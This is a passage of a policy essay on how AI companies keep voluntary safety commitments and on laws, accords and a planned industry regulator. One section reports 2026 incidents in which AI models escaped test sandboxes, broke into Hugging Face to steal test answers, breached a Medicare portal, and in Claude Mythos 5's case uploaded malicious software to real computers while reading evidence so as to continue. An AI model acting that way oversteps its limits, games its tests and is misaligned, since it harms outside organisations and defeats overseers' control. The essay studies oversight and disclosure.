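According to TIME, the product manager Tulsee Doshi said on 3 April that Google had run safety tests, but that this was an "experimental" release and the card would come with the production version. A spokesperson also told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short card with a brief section on safety. The card did not mention outside testers, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*.

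Google added a 17-page document on 28 April. It reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and mentioned external testers without naming them. A longer report followed in late June.

On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI organised. They included the former defence secretary Des Browne. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they called the delay a "failure to honour" the promise and objected to how little the first card said about outside evaluations. They asked Google to do three things:

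- treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it
- publish safety reports on a fixed timetable
- name the outside testers, including government bodies, and give the dates of their tests

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the British government's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had checked the model. It told TIME that the others were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

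On a literal reading, Google has a good defence. Commitment I requires a company to assess the risks before it deploys a model, and Google says it did. The text doesn't require outside testing before release or set a date for the report. PauseAI itself concludes that Google violated the "spirit" of commitment I, which is a weaker charge than a breach.

Google's record on commitment VIII is worse. It took five months to name the outsiders who had tested the model, and did so only after journalists asked and the parliamentarians had written their letter. Its use of "experimental" is also hard to defend. If deployment begins only when a company calls a product finished, the company can serve hundreds of millions of people before it has to report anything.

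OpenAI and xAI did no better. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after the launch, the same delay as Google's. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a safety report for it by the end of August. PauseAI's British director said the group had singled out Google because its AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London. That was a sensible choice for British campaigners, but the parliamentarians had no more power over Google than other members of the public.

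### When a company interprets its own framework

Two disputes in February 2026 were about whether a company's framework applied to a particular product. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that such a model needs those safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the Midas Project's reading wrong but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

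Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI may well have intended the meaning it now claims, but it wrote the rule, interpreted it and announced that interpretation on the day it benefited from it. The article also points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

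The other case concerned an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Google's Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. The answer has some merit, since a model does not acquire new knowledge of viruses by thinking for longer. However, the framework refers to performance, and it is hard to see why a score that more than doubled would not count.

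Stelling and colleagues had anticipated such problems. They found the frameworks of limited use for holding companies accountable, because vague promises make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

### A study of earlier promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested an older set of promises more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Fifteen companies made these eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports the results of its safety evaluations. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Leaks and press reports did not count.

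The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Membership may not be the reason, because the Forum's members are the largest developers and most of them were among the first to sign.

The worst results concerned model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies had promised to protect their weights, and the rubric had three indicators for this: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, scored zero.

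Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. They stress that the companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. A firm may have good reasons not to describe how it catches disloyal employees, and some of the companies mostly use other developers' models and have few weights of their own to guard. The low score does show that the public had almost no way to check the promise, so Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to publish evidence that others can verify.

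The study is only indirect evidence about Seoul. Ten of its sixteen companies also signed the Seoul commitments, and the eight best practices in the Seoul introduction, including the protection of weights, match the eight White House commitments almost one for one, so those companies were partly repeating earlier promises. But the study stopped collecting evidence before the Seoul deadline, and it has no indicator for thresholds or for the promise to hold back a dangerous model. It also leaves out half of the Seoul signatories, including all those based in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

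### Who disclosed the break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into the computer systems of unrelated organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. These break-ins were a harder challenge for self-reporting than late model cards.

| Company whose models were involved | What they entered | How it came out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July. |
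| Anthropic | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic found the cases on 24 July and published them on 30 July. |
| Anthropic | Outside systems, in January | Anthropic found the case in August and published it in September. |
| Google | Three companies | Google told the public after nearly two months, when a newspaper asked. |

In the first case, OpenAI had shut its models in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). The models found a previously unknown flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI did.

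OpenAI's account prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. Three days after finding the cases, Anthropic told the affected organisations it could reach, none of which had noticed anything.

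Anthropic disclosed the incidents quickly but was slow to detect them. The earliest of the three cases dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January case took longer to detect, and Anthropic found it only while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation that METR was preparing but had not yet begun.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta also disclosed a breakout within days of OpenAI. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google was slower and told the public about its case only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Fischer and Presta also describe a second case at OpenAI, in which an agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general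 public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings instead of finishing its own investigation first.

The companies had little or no legal duty to tell the public any of this. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a state official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers disagree on whether OpenAI had to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks it did, while Fischer and Presta call the question unclear. California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI for more details, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

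The Seoul commitments do not fill this gap. They ask companies to "work toward information sharing" and to reward outsiders who find flaws, but do not require them to report incidents to anyone. So what the public learned in July and August depended on a victim speaking up and on companies then choosing to disclose. Several companies disclosed promptly despite some damage to their reputations, which counts in favour of self-reporting. The Google and Medicare cases are what one would expect when each company decides whom to tell and when.

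### When a company revises its own account

A candid company can also be too easy on itself when it first describes an incident. In July, Anthropic wrote that its three cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was part of the exercise.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and 15 real computers had installed it. Anthropic's researchers re-ran the model from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue.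 It also admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own statements about its beliefs.

Anthropic deserves credit for this correction, and it published the transcript of that case so that others could check its analysis. But nobody could have made the correction from the July report alone. It required the full records and the ability to run the model again, and at first only Anthropic had both.

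### Compliance reviews and government testing

A compliance review could give outsiders more information. An independent firm would read a company's internal records and report whether the company followed its own framework. Such a review could have shown what testing Google did before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, or whether OpenAI's staff had interpreted the rule on cyber safeguards the same way before GPT-5.3-Codex was ready. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, but finds that the companies' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent" ones.

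A compliance review measures a company against its own rules, so a company with lax rules would pass easily. The auditors who certified Responsible Care members had the same limitation. A reviewer would also need promises precise enough to check, and many of the frameworks lack them.

Government institutes can avoid this problem because they test the model itself rather than the paperwork. The best-known is Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff are not paid by the industry. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), on 4 August 2026 the institute reported an incident from its own tests, in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Because the institute ran the tests, Anthropic could not have kept the result to itself.

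But the institute depends on companies to hand over their models, and the companies decide when. It received Gemini 2.5 Pro after the public did. Testing a model after release can still find dangers and help fix them, but it cannot stop the release or inform the decision.

### Assessors inside the companies

The newest kind of check gives outsiders access to a company's internal information. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR could see transcripts from well beyond the dates of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could give it confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and both sides had to consent to any extension.

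A broader arrangement followed on 15 October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

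OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
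| Publication | No company veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redactions | Narrow ones, if Anthropic requires them | Confidential information |

These agreements come closer to verification than anything in the Seoul text. An assessor working on site can learn of a test that the company never mentioned, question the engineer who ran it and compare the results with the published report. METR works at both companies, so it may notice if one rates similar results more leniently than the other. Economists used that kind of comparison to catch banks understating their risks.

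Anthropic's terms on publication are stricter on paper, because "narrow" redactions leave less room than "confidential information", which could cover much of what an AI company does. A delay can also defeat the purpose of a report. If an assessor doubts that a model is safe and the company asks for publication to wait until after the launch, customers will learn of the doubt only when they are already using the model. Readers could judge the redactions better if assessors said publicly whether they agreed with each one.

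The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence, because examiners enter a bank under a law and the bank cannot refuse them, whereas METR is inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. METR also has an interest in staying, since its research depends on access to the companies' models and a harsh report could end that access. It introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, so it may want them to succeed. None of this suggests that METR will soften its findings, but INPO's inspectors do not have to worry about being invited back, because a utility that shut them out might lose its insurance.

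Under the Seoul commitments, a company can end any of these checks. It can decline to hire a compliance reviewer, withhold its next model from a government institute or let its agreement with embedded assessors lapse. A contract may bind it for a few weeks or months, but can't be renewed without its consent. The company would still satisfy commitment VIII if it explained that outsiders were no longer involved. The main deterrent is that people would notice and ask why. That deterrent is stronger for Anthropic and OpenAI, which announced their assessors prominently, than for companies that never let any in. Eight signatories had published no framework by December 2025, so an assessor had no document to check them against.

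## After Seoul: laws, a White House accord and a planned industry regulator

Voluntary promises can become the basis for a law or a reason not to pass one. The European Union and California now require the largest developers to write safety frameworks. Congress has not agreed on a law for frontier AI, and the companies and the White House have added new promises to the old ones.

Companies used to present such promises as temporary. They intended to keep their 2023 pledges to the White House until regulation covered substantially the same issues, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). More than three years later, there is still no such federal regulation.

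### What the European Union made compulsory

European governments gave the EU's AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that the companies' Seoul commitments became public, so the commitments did not inspire the Act. The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) carries that risk. Developers must test these models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. The European Commission published it in July 2025.

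Seoul's influence is easier to see in the Code. Its safety chapter requires a company to write a framework, define levels of risk in advance, and go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable under the company's own criteria. This is close to what the Seoul signatories had promised. Several had published frameworks by then, which probably made it harder for them to call the requirement unworkable.

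Officials can examine much more under the Code than under the Seoul text. A company must give the EU's AI Office its full framework and a report on each new model, normally by the day the model goes on sale. It must also let independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. After a serious incident, the company must file a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

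Under the Act itself, the Commission can demand documents, test a model directly and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office's investigation into how OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack is an early test of whether the Commission will use these powers.

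By August 2025, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act.

Like any company that refuses to sign the Code, Meta must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does. A company that abandons the Seoul commitments has no such obligation. IBM and Mistral both signed the Code, but by December 2025 neither had published the frontier safety framework it promised at Seoul. If their models are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, the Commission can demand the document that the British and South Korean governments never collected.

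European companies and their foreign rivals still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code sets no maximum probability of a disaster. But an official can now order a company to improve safeguards that the official finds inadequate. On paper, this passes the first of the five tests, whether anyone can make a threshold stricter against the company's wishes.

### California's second attempt

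California is a better place to look for displacement, because its legislature passed a stronger bill first. SB 1047, which reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors every year. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them. The Seoul commitments were then four months old, and companies could point to them as proof that they were already acting, but that does not show that the commitments influenced the veto.

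Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. According to its opening findings, major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough to protect the public. This is direct evidence that a voluntary practice led to a law. It also helps explain why the law is mild, since legislators required what the leading companies were already doing.

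The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models

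The law also protects employees who report dangers and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Act and Code | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the framework | The company | The company, to the Code's requirements | The company, on topics the law lists |
| What officials can routinely see | Whatever the company offers | The full framework and a report on each model | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks |
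| Can officials test the model? | Only if the company agrees | Yes | The law gives them no such power |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while the maximum Californian fine for one violation would equal about ten minutes of revenue. The Californian fine alone would not deter anyone from releasing a profitable model, though the legal fees and embarrassment from a lawsuit by the attorney general would hurt a company more than the fine.

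### A duty to keep one's own promise

SB 53 largely holds a company to a framework it wrote itself. The company must explain in the framework how it sets and checks its thresholds, but the law does not specify how strict they must be. A developer may loosen a threshold as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Google DeepMind could therefore make its threshold for AI research vaguer again, though it would now be legally required to explain why.

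The law may even encourage vagueness. A company that promises to block 99% of dangerous requests breaks the law if it blocks only 95%, but one that promises "appropriate" safeguards is hard to sue. Some Canadian chemical companies balked at their industry's first statement of principles partly for this reason.

In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's review of SB 53 a year after it passed, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's basic design. They argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence, which legislators can then use to write better rules. The state is supposed to verify what companies claim.

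According to the review, California still has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues also call for a stronger system of outside evaluation, and want the state to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which an AI system breaks into a company and steals data, may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because the law's definition depends mostly on death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe.

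For now, oversight relies more on trust than on verification. A law that produces evidence is still useful if legislators act on that evidence. According to Ziosi and colleagues, New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. People who understand such laws are in demand. Since working on the review, one of its writers has joined the Californian office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are ordinary in a field with few experts, but they make independence harder to maintain.

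### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called its Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

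It consists of four layers of controls and audits. According to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), the controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". The accord had no deadlines at first. In December, the companies agreed dates with a White House task force, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

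| Layer | What each company should do | By when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checks | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External checks | Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

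The accord improves on the Seoul text in one respect. All six companies have now promised to hire an outsider, whereas at Seoul companies promised only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". Anthropic and OpenAI already had assessors working inside the company, so the promise matters most for the other four.

But the auditor judges whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Responsible Care's auditors worked under the same limitation, and certification had no detectable effect on pollution or accidents. The company also chooses its auditor, and the auditor has no deadline. None of the four layers includes a threshold at which a company must stop. In that respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which all six companies had signed.

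It is also unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadlines, as LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. In October the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or a "failure to take responsibility". One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies would warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

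The accord came when federal legislation was stuck. Duball calls the accord a stopgap in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and reports that Trump still opposed a federal law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made Congress's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

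There was already so much opposition that the accord can hardly have caused the deadlock, but it could prolong it by giving politicians something to cite instead of passing laws. The accord leaves open whether legislation is needed, stating that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Its supporters disagreed about how much it had settled. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed that it was only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same words. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read his statement as treating the job as done.

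A more serious danger is that Congress could use a voluntary scheme to justify overriding state laws. According to Duball, it has tried to override state AI rules before. If it overrode SB 53 and left only the accord, a weak scheme would have replaced a stronger rule already in force. That would be a clearer case of displacement than any effect CORSIA had on the European carbon market.

In December 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the ten principles. They call for AI that is safe, honest and under human control, and for protection of the environment. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether they bind anyone. They are more general than the Seoul commitments, so a breach would be even harder to show.

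### The attempt to create a federal watchdog

Three of the signatories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had wanted something stronger than the accord. Each published a proposal for federal governance of AI in June 2026, according to Thomas (2026), a lawyer who had been arguing since April for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google's proposal used the same structure.

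Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took up the idea in an essay on 14 July, proposing an American body that would test the most powerful models before their release. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need large amounts of computing power and would have to compete with the companies for staff. Its supporters included the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Republican senator Dave McCormick, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Within days the administration was considering its own version, though its funding and the SEC's role remained unclear, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

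The White House drafted an executive order. Li Jia (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, writes that the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the stall to too little support inside the administration.

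This is the strongest evidence so far that a voluntary AI scheme has replaced a stricter one. A specific proposal existed, two powerful executives opposed it, and that autumn both signed an accord with no penalties. The evidence still falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The story rests on unnamed sources, and a president who disliked new rules might have dropped the order anyway. The industry was also divided, with three of its leading companies asking for federal oversight. Young found that lobbying on bank capital depended on whether businesses agreed with each other, but here the companies that wanted less regulation got their way despite the division.

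### A standards authority without the government

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

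As Li Jia describes the plan, the authority would:

1. support outside testing of models before release
2. set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
3. define how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
4. certify independent auditors

The third task would fill the largest gap in the Seoul commitments. Nobody currently has the job of deciding what "sufficient" resources are, or whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment. The fourth could strengthen the White House accord, because a company that has promised to hire an auditor could no longer pick anyone it liked.

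The authority's planners have not decided whether it should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubt that the center has the resources to keep up. The planners also have not decided who can or must join. Meta and many developers of open models (those that anyone can download and run) would probably be outside the first round of assessments, although their models could come under the standards later. It is also unclear what would happen to a company that failed an assessment.

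People under discussion for senior posts include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the head of METR. Some candidates had not yet been approached. Well-known outsiders would make the authority more independent than the Forum, whose directors all work for its members, but only if they could overrule the companies that fund them. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new body mainly to answer public concern.

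### How the plan compares with FINRA

| | FINRA | The planned AI authority, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Federal law, under SEC supervision | The companies' own agreement |
| Membership | Firms that deal in securities with the public must generally join | Undecided |
| Rules | Most changes need SEC approval after public comment | No outside approval reported |
| Checks | Inspects its members | Would certify auditors, and might test models |
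| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion from the industry | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | None reported |

FINRA's power comes almost entirely from the law. A broker cannot leave FINRA and keep trading with the public, so expulsion ends its business. The Cato Institute (2026) describes the SEC as a "public backstop" that reviews FINRA's rules and has the final say on important decisions. Without a similar law, an AI company could leave the new authority after a bad report and lose little, unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership.

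Public supervision also makes it legally easier for an industry body to be strict. In 1975, the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC supervised them. An AI authority with no public supervisor would lack that protection, and its lawyers would probably give it the same cautious advice the Forum receives. In November 2024, however, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much power unsupervised.

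FINRA's history shows the use of a supervisor with legal power, in its case the SEC. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many of the largest Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. As with chemical pollution, outsiders had found the problem using public data. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, ran the market and was supposed to police those dealers. The SEC censured it in 1996 for failing to do so and made it spend an extra $100 million on enforcement.

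It has failed since then too. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, despite receiving credible warnings about Stanford years earlier. The SEC also missed both frauds for years, so FINRA's private status cannot fully explain its failure.

Other critics think FINRA has too much power. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) summarises an earlier piece in which an opponent called such bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state", opaque and accountable to nobody. The Examiner article still supports one for AI, on the grounds that official rule-making is too slow for the technology. Small brokers complain about the cost of compliance, and the number of member firms fell from about 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. A financial crisis, mergers and cheap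 online trading also drove firms out, so the fall does not prove that the rules did.

### Do the leading companies want to shut out rivals?

Sacks made the best-known version of this charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws he said were hurting start-ups. According to Axios, he also called the legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026 "regulatory capture". Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them and whose interests they protected.

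Developers of open models have a more specific worry, because they cannot monitor how people use a model after its release or recall it if someone finds a dangerous flaw. A standard that required either would suit Anthropic and OpenAI, which run their most advanced models on their own servers, but could be impossible for developers of open models to meet. Li Jia reports fears that the planned authority could create such a barrier. Standards written by three companies with similar products could easily have this effect even if nobody intended it.

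Secrecy can also exclude rivals, because companies that can read the rules have an advantage over those that can't. In August 2026, the Trump administration told a few technology companies that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those at the meeting, according to a headline in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Semafor reported concern that companies outside the briefing might not take part because they knew too little about the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the plan a "de facto licensing regime".

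The laws passed so far give less support to the charge. SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up can ignore most of them. Amodei cited this exemption in a 2025 reply to Sacks and added that Anthropic sells to many start-ups and has no reason to harm them. That argument is more convincing for start-ups that buy from Anthropic than for those that compete with it. A start-up that succeeded with its own frontier model would reach the revenue limit fairly soon, although by then it could probably afford to write a safety report.

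The critics also have interests of their own. Cohere's framework received the lowest score in the SaferAI study, and the company would have more work to do than its rivals to meet almost any common standard. Meta and Nvidia are among the largest companies, yet their chief executives opposed the federal watchdog, which suggests that strict rules do not reliably favour companies of that size.

### Or do they want to keep the rules weak?

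Critics on the other side fear that self-policing protects the public too little. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued after the accord that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies could reduce the risks. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and in December he asked Congress for a standalone regulator and compulsory safety disclosures.

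The companies mostly reply that they agree. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can point to their June 2026 proposals and their attempt to get federal oversight. They had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. In November, Amodei asked for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. OpenAI, which once fought California's law, has asked the state to toughen it.

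These calls are better evidence of support for regulation than general praise is, because a government with power to block training could cost Anthropic a great deal. But companies can support a law in principle and then fight over the definitions, deadlines and penalties that decide whether it works. The Forum, which all three belong to, has already asked for narrow definitions of the incidents that companies must report.

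A regulator designed to answer one of the two charges is also more exposed to the other. An authority with no legal backing can neither keep a rival out of the market nor make a reckless company stop. Giving it FINRA's power to expel members would let it do both. The SEC tries to limit that risk by publishing FINRA's proposed rules, letting competitors object and requiring its own approval before most of them take effect. The Cato Institute suggests a narrower version for AI, in which accredited evaluators would test only some models, for specific dangers such as cyberattacks. A smaller developer would then have fewer rules to meet, although someone would still have to decide which models were dangerous enough to test.

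Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which will make it harder for companies to blame deadlock for the lack of a federal law, though Trump could still veto a bill. If a serious bill appears, the amendments companies ask for will be better evidence of what they want than their essays and open letters.
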